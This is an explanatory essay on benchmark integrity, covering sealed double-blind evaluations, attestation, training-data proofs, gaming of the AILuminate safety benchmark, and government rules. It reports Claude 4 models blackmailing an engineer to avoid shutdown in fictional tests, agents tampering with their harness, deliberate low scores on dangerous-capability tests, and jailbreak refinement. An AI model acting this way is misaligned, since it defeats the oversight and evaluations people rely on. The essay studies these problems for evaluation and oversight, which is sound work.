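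Consumer-protection law can apply even when a company has no agreement with the benchmark's maintainer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and many states let buyers sue over misleading advertising. In *Norcia v. Samsung*, a buyer of the Galaxy S4 phone accused Samsung of programming it to run faster when it was being tested. MLPerf's ban on benchmark detection covers this kind of conduct. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. It did not rule on whether the accusation was true, and Samsung later settled.

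Anyone could buy and test the phone in that case, but a buyer can't inspect a language model's training data. The buyer would also have to show that the claim was misleading in a way that mattered to customers. That would be harder if the developer had reported a real score without saying how it got the score.

Securities law protects investors, but in a typical US fraud suit they have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An inflated score at the center of a startup's pitch to investors might be important enough, but a few extra points on one of thirty benchmarks probably would not be.

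If a lawsuit survives the early stages, a US court can order a developer to hand over its data records and internal messages, and can make its staff testify under oath. Benchmark maintainers cannot compel either. But the plaintiff needs enough specific evidence to get that far, and a former employee or a leaked message is more likely to provide it than a contamination test.

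## Sealed testing in which neither side sees the other's secrets

A court can force a developer to open its files, but only after someone suspects a breach. Sealed testing is meant to prevent one kind of leak by letting an outsider test a developer's secret model without either side seeing the other's secrets, including the test questions.

Normally, either the evaluator or the developer must risk exposing its secrets. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer receives them as readable text. If the evaluator runs the model itself, the developer must hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and which a competitor could copy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

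Evaluators therefore usually send the questions and, like ARC Prize, rely on the developer's promise not to store them. A misconfigured server can break that promise without anyone noticing. This also hurts honest developers, who can't prove that the questions never leaked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods were especially poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

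### Protected hardware and attestation

Sealed testing takes place in a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as "a protected slice of the processor and memory". The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates at startup and destroys at shutdown, so the machine's owner would find only scrambled data if they removed the memory.

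The evaluator also needs to know which program will receive its questions, since a program inside the environment could simply send them to the developer. Attestation addresses this. It is signed evidence from the hardware about which program is running, and it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
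2. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to.
5. The report also contains an encryption key that the environment has just created. The evaluator uses it to encrypt the questions, which only that environment can then read.

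A fingerprint means little unless the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

The evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because attestation is worthless if the secret numbers leak, and anything the fingerprints don't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a security company's account of one such system, advises developers to fingerprint critical data and never to trust data that hasn't been fingerprinted.

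Protected hardware doesn't secure the rest of a company's systems. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on protected hardware.

### One test from approval to score

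Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short program that reads both bank balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each would read the program, use attestation to confirm that it is the one running, and then send a balance.

A model test is harder because both sides may also want to hide some of their code. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and so can the evaluator's grading method. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator then doesn't need to read the hidden code to know that it can't transmit the questions.

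The test itself has six steps:

1. One side rents the protected machine. This gives it one privilege, the ability to switch the machine off.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practice with.
4. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code.
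5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The machine runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two agreed on, or to both. They then shut the machine down.

The last step, releasing the output, also needs checking. A dishonest developer could write code that hides the questions inside the model's answers, and would learn the questions if it received those answers. A dishonest evaluator could label a copy of the weights "results". Both sides therefore have to agree on what the output contains as well as who gets it.

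### The trial with public materials

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried the method in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software handles the uploads and approvals. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used only public materials. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

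The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machine needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the files, run the test and return the results. The participants spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the test. They did not try to hide the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to keep secret.

### The August 2026 pilot

On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a secret model with secret questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran separate tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *The Launch of AVERI*, founder Miles Brundage calls the institute a nonprofit think tank that wants to make outside audits of leading AI developers effective and universal.

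OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* sets out what was hidden from whom.

| Party | What it brought to the test | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model and the code to run it | Both sets of prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate | The model's weights |
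| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context | The model's weights |

No model had ever processed the AILuminate prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI accepted no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a score for the model. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure works, but the public can't learn from it how safe Gemini is.

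The test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's 2023 measurements. As in the 2024 trial, the larger burden was people's time, here spent on legal agreements and code review.

The model was also easy to accommodate. Google had presented it as the fastest and cheapest of its family, and it was 13 months old, based on the July 22, 2025 date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need a cluster of at least 13 chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal information about the model.

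### What the evaluators had to take on trust

In the full design, nobody can read the questions unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire. But in the pilot, the cloud company was also the developer under test, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the setup fell short of the design in other ways:

- Google could not run the model entirely on open-source components without a large engineering effort. Some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
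- Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints of the operating system. But outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore slightly too strong. To see them, Google would probably have had to tamper with its own code or its attestation service. This could hardly happen by accident, so the pilot protected well against careless leaks but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Running the test on another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would help, but Google would then have to trust the hardware to protect its weights on a competitor's machine.

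The term "double-blind" also overstates the protection that sealed testing gives. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received which treatment, so their expectations can't bias the results. AVERI's staff, by contrast, knew they were grading Gemini. Sealed testing hides the questions and the weights, but it doesn't protect against a grader who is biased for or against the company. An evaluator could reduce that risk by mixing in answers from other models before grading.

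### Which promises become technical facts

If the hardware works and both sides have checked all the code, several honor-system rules no longer depend on the developer's word.

| Rule | With sealed testing |
|---|---|
| Do not store or train on the official test questions | The developer never receives them |
| Do not exceed the submission limit | No run starts without the evaluator's approval |
| Use the agreed harness | Attestation identifies the software that ran |
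| Do not let an agent look up answers online | The evaluator can insist on a machine without internet access |
| Do not train on copies from elsewhere | Still a promise |
| Do not submit only the best of many private versions | Still a promise, because the developer can compare versions on other tests |
| Sell the same model that earned the score | Still a promise, unless customers also receive attestation |

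Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop an AI agent that tampers with its harness, because the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the fingerprints they describe record software as it loads, so the machine would have to keep taking new ones throughout the test to catch later tampering.

A sealed test, like any hidden test set, doesn't show whether the model trained on the sources behind the questions or on similar problems. If a contractor who wrote the questions also posted them online and the model trained on them, its score will be as inflated as it would be on an unsealed test.

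A sealed test also doesn't show that the developer sells the model it submitted. The software layers that Trask and colleagues list for attestation do not include the weights, which the developer uploads later. An evaluator would need a separate fingerprint of the weights, and customers would need to see the same fingerprint when they use the product. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove an evaluation ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details.

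Part of this already exists for customers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt it has approved for use. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which uses protected hardware to keep customers' prompts secret. If developers offered this widely and included a fingerprint of the weights, a switch like the one between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 would be easy to spot. But even a tiny update changes the fingerprint completely, so a developer that updates its model weekly would have to repeat the test or persuade customers that the changes didn't matter.

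Sealing a test can't fix a bad benchmark either. It may even make errors like FrontierMath's harder to find, because a developer that sees neither the questions nor its model's answers can't point out mistakes in the answer key.

### Proving what a model trained on

Cryptographers and machine learning researchers are working on how to check whether a developer trained its model on the test items, which sealed testing leaves open. Ideally, the developer publishes one commitment to its training data and another to its weights. A commitment reveals nothing useful about what it covers, but the developer can't change that material later without detection. The developer then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which works this way and lets auditors ask questions about the hidden data afterwards.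 A benchmark maintainer could ask how many test items the data contains.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper but less certain method. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor can then make three kinds of checks:

- A model tends to fit the data it has just seen unusually well. Each saved copy should therefore show this effect for the data listed immediately before it.
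- A fingerprint of the whole dataset determines the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single bit would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset to match a finished model.
- The auditor can repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it leads to nearly the same weights.

Without the repeated training, the new checks used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. Choi and colleagues tested them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the checks detected several kinds of forged transcript.

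They are a poor fit for detecting benchmark contamination, though, because they can miss small additions of undeclared data. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. A benchmark of 1,000 items with 200 tokens each has 200,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of that. They also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance. Finally, the auditor has to see the developer's data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had proposed a way to avoid this, in which the auditor receives only fingerprints and a trusted computer cluster runs the checks.

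A zero-knowledge proof would give much stronger assurance. It convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove how it trained a model while keeping the data and weights secret. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run one after another would take 184 days. GPT-2 is 12 times larger than that image network and is itself tiny by current standards.

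*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), and only for a small set of added parameters. The proof shows that each batch came from the committed dataset. But it doesn't cover the model's original training, so it can't rule out that test items were in that earlier data.

Liang and colleagues' system can handle models with up to 13 billion parameters because, despite its name, it proves nothing about training. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. Producing the proof for a 512-token sequence takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The team calculated these times from measurements of separate parts of the computation.

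Fixing the weights first prevents the developer from tuning the model to the auditor's questions before the test. But unlike in a sealed test, the developer sees the questions afterwards, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. And if a question was already in the training data, the result will be inflated but the proof will still be valid.

A more modest approach is to let outsiders search the training data without seeing it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, in which outsiders used PySyft to investigate a private dataset. A benchmark maintainer could search for its test items in the same way, but the search would have the usual limits of text searches and would cover only the data the developer chose to supply.

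## Whether safety benchmarks need stronger enforcement

Most of the rules and checks described so far come from capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. Safety benchmarks measure whether a model behaves acceptably or could cause harm, and a false result on one seems more serious. MLCommons audits entrants to MLPerf, its speed benchmark, but has much less power to check developers who enter AILuminate, its safety benchmark.

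### How AILuminate works

AILuminate sends a chatbot prompts that try to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm. Each item is a single prompt and a single answer. MLCommons launched the benchmark in December 2024 and added French in version 1.1, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* now lists English, French and Chinese versions. It also lists a separate benchmark, still a draft at version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

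Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to use them.

| Test | Prompts | Scorer | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private scorer | No |
| Official | 12,000 hidden | MLCommons' private scorer | Yes |

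The private scorer consists of several language models that judge each answer, plus a rule for combining their verdicts. MLCommons keeps the rule secret so that nobody can use it to get a perfect score. After an official test, the developer receives a grade report but no list of the prompts its system failed. MLCommons asks developers not to record, share or train on the prompts.

The documentation is inconsistent about where the demo prompts come from. The *Technical Users* page says they are a random tenth of the official test, while the FAQ says they come from the practice set. If the *Technical Users* page were right, anyone could download a tenth of the hidden prompts from GitHub. That page is probably wrong, since MLCommons treats the official prompts as confidential.

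### What MLCommons can check

The written rules in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) discourage any technique likely to raise the score without making the system safer to the same degree. For example, a developer may not study the hazard categories and tune its system to refuse questions about those topics. The system the developer advertises must also have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested, which would rule out a switch like Meta's with Llama 4.

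MLCommons can check compliance through "technical measures and periodic declarations". It can withdraw the right to use its trademarks, correct the record publicly, or impose a permanent ban, even for an accidental violation. But the ban applies to the "system under test", and under the FAQ, any change to a system's workflow, such as a new system prompt, makes it a different system. On a literal reading, a permanent ban would not stop a developer from entering its next model.

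Neither the paper nor the FAQ gives MLCommons a right to inspect a developer's training data, code or logs. MLCommons only sends prompts and sees the answers, whereas an MLPerf auditor can rerun tasks on the company's own machine. Part of this difference makes sense, because MLCommons runs the official AILuminate test itself and so doesn't need to audit the harness, but it has no similar view of how the model was trained.

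An appendix to the paper lists about 50 ways a benchmark can fail and which precautions version 1.0 had adopted. A license forbids training on the practice prompts. MLCommons had not adopted a canary string, monitoring of the internet for leaked prompts, or signed agreements with developers to back up the license. It refused to run official tests on demand, and it planned to add new prompts periodically and compare scores on new and old ones.

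The license also has a gap, because the 1,200 demo prompts come under a Creative Commons license that allows any use with attribution. MLCommons recommends them as examples to people developing their own training data.

Another difficulty is that MLCommons encourages developers to use the practice tests while they tune their models. When it announced its assurance program, MLCommons (2026) offered official testing and practice testing "to guide iterative model tuning", and mentioned no audits. Repeated practice runs let a developer fit its model to the prompts without training on them. The online version also shows how the private scorer classified each answer. With enough of these classifications, a developer could probably train a model to imitate the scorer, even though the scorer itself stays secret.

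The official prompts are also exposed whenever a chatbot runs on its developer's servers. The 2026 sealed pilot avoided this for one set of AILuminate prompts, but ordinary official tests still rely on the developer not to store the prompts it receives.

MLCommons has stricter publicity rules for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, than for MLPerf. MLPerf entrants can publish unreviewed results if they label them "unverified", whereas the *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any unofficial result. This stops a developer from advertising a practice score as a safety grade, but it doesn't help if the developer trained on the prompts before taking the official test.

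### How 37 prompts could change a grade

AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent by the share of their answers that violate its standard. Most grades depend on how this violation rate compares with a reference rate, which MLCommons bases on the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference rate. Excellent requires a violation rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference rate.

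Suppose the reference fails on 1% of prompts. A chatbot that fails on 48 of 12,000 prompts has a failure rate of 0.4% and is graded Very Good. If its developer used leaked prompts to fix 37 of those failures, the rate would fall to 0.09% and the grade would rise to Excellent, even though the 37 prompts make up only 0.3% of the test. On a capability benchmark of the same size, 37 more correct answers would raise the score by 0.3 percentage points, a difference few readers would care about.

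The developer could find its model's failures without a list from MLCommons. If its servers had stored the hidden prompts during an earlier test, it could run them again, judge the answers with an open-source scorer, and train the model to answer the failed ones properly. It could also train on the stored prompts without intending to cheat, if they ended up in its ordinary safety training.

The model's behavior on other dangerous questions might barely change. If users' questions resembled the test prompts, a buyer relying on the Excellent grade would expect fewer than 1,000 harmful answers per million such questions but would get about 4,000.

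Grades for single categories are even more fragile, because each category has only 1,000 hidden prompts. With the same 1% reference, a system with five failures in a category earns Very Good. It would need to fix only four or five of those failures to earn Excellent, depending on whether a rate of exactly 0.1% counts. The paper's wording is inconsistent on that point.

MLCommons' plan to compare new prompts with old ones could catch this, but the comparison is weak when failures are rare. Suppose it adds 1,200 new prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.4% will fail about five of them, while its score on the old prompts predicts about one. Five failures would be strong evidence of a problem. But such a model would fail three or fewer nearly 30% of the time, and a model that deserved its grade would fail three or more about 10% of the time.

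At this level, scorer errors matter as much as leaks. Ghosh and colleagues say they designed the scorer to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it often flags safe ones. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, a safe chatbot would get about 12 failures and might not get Excellent. A developer could then improve its grade by learning which harmless phrases the scorer flags.

No system was close to Excellent when AILuminate came out, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports Good and Very Good grades for several leading models. The example therefore describes a danger that will grow as models improve, because a few prompts can decide a grade once failures are rare.

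### Why a false pass may do more harm

Someone who buys a model because of an inflated mathematics score gets a worse tool than expected. Most of the harm falls on the buyer, who will probably notice it. A false pass on AILuminate could hurt people who never chose the model or saw its grade, such as the victim of a crime that a chatbot helped plan. The company that deployed the chatbot might not hear about the harm for a long time, or might not connect it with the model.

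The scores are also meant to support decisions about release. Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate gives a single overall grade so that people without technical training can answer questions like "Should I release this system?" and "Should I buy this system?" The assurance program would turn the results into a risk label for procurement and corporate governance. A person who sees only the label can't tell whether a model became safer or only learned to do well on the test.

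Training a model on a safety test may also teach it to pass without fixing what made it fail. If a model fails on blackmail scenarios because it puts its own goals above everything else, training it to refuse blackmail may leave those priorities intact. Evaluators would then no longer be able to use the test to detect them.

### What happened when Anthropic trained on test-like cases

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. Anthropic had earlier put models into fictional dilemmas, including one where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. The team looked for training that would stop this, experimenting mostly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

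The team began by generating tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team trained Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well, then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Approximate amount | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
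|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that explained the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the test but differed in separate automated audits, which put them in other situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained to give ethical advice did better, although its training was much less like the test and used a small fraction of the data.

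Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on such scenarios is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

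This supports the argument that training on a safety test can hide a fault, but it is less clear that enforcing the usual rules more strongly would help. The training scenarios were new, so a canary string would not have marked them, and a search for copied test items would have found nothing. A hidden set built the same way as the test would probably have shown the same false improvement. Anthropic detected the problem because it had a different kind of test and knew what it had trained on.

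The finding comes from one company's models. The audits are also imperfect because they, too, rely on artificial situations. In a later project on automated alignment research, Anthropic described evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

The effect also occurs outside safety. Most of Olmo 3's gains from training on benchmark items did not carry over to related benchmarks. But the error is harder to discover in safety tests. A programmer notices within a day that a model can't fix bugs, while a customer may never see a tendency toward blackmail, because it may appear only when the model has both a motive and an opportunity.

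### Reasons not to single out safety tests

MLCommons sees little need for policing. It writes in its FAQ that there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark", and points to broad industry agreement that AI systems should not create undue risks. A developer whose chatbot harms people can face lawsuits and lose customers, regardless of the chatbot's benchmark grade. Cheating would also deprive the developer of information it needs for its own safety work.

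That argument is convincing over several years but weaker in the week before a launch, when a team may badly want a good grade and expect to replace the model within months. It also depends on the grade not mattering too much. The assurance program's labels are intended to be used in purchasing, and if large customers begin to require a Very Good label, the reward for cheating will rise. MLCommons would then need more enforcement.

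Developers are also closely involved in AILuminate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had people in the working group, and companies that sponsored the first version could choose to have their systems included in the public results. Their involvement gives MLCommons technical expertise and money, and makes developers more likely to accept the results. It also makes a harsh penalty against a major participant seem less likely, though there is no sign that MLCommons has ever treated one leniently.

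Stronger enforcement usually means more secrecy, which makes results harder to check. Outsiders can't see AILuminate's official prompts, its scorer or the data that trained the scorer. A developer that gets a bad grade can't tell whether its answers were harmful or the scorer was wrong. MLCommons offers to investigate if the official grade differs greatly from a practice grade, but an error that affects both tests would go unnoticed.

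Scoring errors in safety benchmarks are harder to spot than mistakes in a mathematics problem, because people can agree on a corrected formula but may disagree about whether an answer to a question on medication is dangerous or helpful. Ghosh and colleagues consider scorer error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and say that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. They also say that the prompts follow American cultural norms. Outsiders could examine how those norms affect individual verdicts much more easily if they could see the verdicts.

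Some scrutiny is possible without publishing the prompts. UL Research Institutes is developing what MLCommons calls the "Benchmarks' Benchmark", which rates how reliably maintainers build and run their benchmarks. The list of precautions in the AILuminate paper is an early version. It revealed the missing canary and the lack of signed agreements, but a checklist of this kind can't be used to judge whether a given answer deserved a failing mark.

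A benchmark may also test too little to justify the cost of keeping its grades honest. Every model in Stanford HAI's comparison became less safe under jailbreak attempts, including those with good AILuminate grades. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts for individual models and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. AILuminate's fixed prompts don't simulate an attacker who adapts in this way. A safety team with a limited budget might learn more from a new kind of test than from proving that no developer had trained on the existing one.

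The FAQ acknowledges that a system can also do well by refusing to answer. AILuminate doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that declined every question about medicine or the law could get a good grade and be nearly useless to many users. The rule against tuning a system to refuse particular topics is meant to prevent this, but MLCommons would have trouble telling such tuning from ordinary caution. Without access to the developer's files, it could still check by adding harmless questions on the same topics and publishing the refusal rate beside the grade.

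The boundary between safety and capability benchmarks is also unclear. OpenAI has used SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, in its framework for deciding how dangerous a model might be. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmark results on a model's capabilities are among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk" and must meet stricter safety duties. Strong enforcement for safety benchmarks alone would not cover those scores.

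Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting. Most of these methods are benchmarks that score capability on fixed tasks, so an insurer that relied on such a score would be using a measure of capability to estimate harm.

### When a developer wants a low score

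Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a weapon or break into a computer network. A high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, so the developer has a reason to prefer a low one. Most integrity rules guard against inflated scores and offer no protection against artificially low ones.

| Test | Score a developer may want | How it could get that score unfairly | A check that could help |
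|---|---|---|---|
| Programming ability | High | Train on the items or report the best of many versions | New items and an independent rerun |
| Harmful behavior | Few failures | Train on similar cases or refuse whole topics | A different kind of test and harmless questions on the same topics |
| Dangerous ability | Low | Allow few attempts, supply poor tools or count refusals as inability | A rerun with better tools, more attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse |

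Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, because the model has memorized the answers. This may lead to unnecessary precautions, but it won't cause anyone to release the model too early. The error that matters most is underestimating the danger, and a search for leaked test items will miss it. Even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal that the developer had given the model too little time to complete the test.

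The rule against reporting only the best attempt also needs to change. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. On a leaderboard, 10% is the fair figure, and reporting only a successful run would be misleading. But an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who reports only the 10% figure therefore understates the danger from repeated attempts.

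Rules about cheating by agents can mislead in the same way. Counting only clean solves is reasonable on a leaderboard because it prevents undeserved credit. But a safety team that relied on the clean solves GPT-5.4 achieved in the Dreadnode study when given no instruction would badly underestimate what the model could do.

### What governments require

The US government's main measure is a voluntary accord with six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which the White House announced on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

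The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

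None of these commitments mentions benchmarks, contamination or the conditions of a test. Stan notes that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company can meet the December date by signing a contract. An auditor could still examine how the company produced its safety scores if the contract gave the auditor access to training data and the results of unreported runs. But the companies choose and hire the auditors, and the published timetable doesn't require companies to grant that access.

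Bills before Congress would go further by regulating the leading developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. The effect of any such bill on benchmark integrity would depend mainly on whether an evaluator could inspect training data and records or only test the finished model.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized, up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they filtered it. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation and run its own evaluations, with independent experts if necessary. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect information.

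The Act does not specifically ban training on a benchmark or reporting the best of many runs. But the AI Office, unlike MLCommons, has legal authority to ask about training data. It could use that authority to check a doubtful safety score, although a developer's records might be incomplete.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It also calls for developers to minimize the risk that their tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities. This addresses the temptation to report low scores on tests of dangerous abilities more directly than most benchmark rules do.

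### The decision should set the standard

The strongest arguments for stricter enforcement concern how people use a score. A researcher who uses AILuminate to compare two training methods in the lab doesn't need an auditor. Much more care was needed when OpenAI used a programming test to judge how dangerous a model was, even though the test contained only software bugs. The strictness of enforcement should therefore depend on the decision based on the score, especially on who would suffer if the score were wrong and whether anyone could undo the damage.

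| Decision | If the score is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher chooses a model for an experiment | The researcher loses time and can switch models | The developer's own result |
| A company chooses a chatbot for its customers | Customers may be harmed, but the company can replace the chatbot | A result from the maintainer for the exact version on sale |
| A developer or regulator decides that a potentially dangerous model is safe to release | Outsiders may suffer serious and permanent harm | Outside tests of several kinds with new items, plus access to training records and unreported runs |

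A maintainer can't apply this standard alone, because it often doesn't know how people will use its scores. Years after students and professors build a programming benchmark, a company may require a minimum score on it before releasing a model. The builders can't be expected to have arranged audits in advance. Whoever relies on the score is better placed to demand evidence. A regulator can refuse to accept a result without training records, and a large customer can write similar conditions into a contract.

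The useful checks still depend on what a test measures. Tests of harmful behavior need unfamiliar situations, because a model can learn to behave well in situations it has practiced but not in others. Tests of dangerous ability need an evaluator who tries hard to make the model succeed. Maintainers have a separate reason to keep some questions in these tests secret, since a detailed question about making a weapon could help someone make one.
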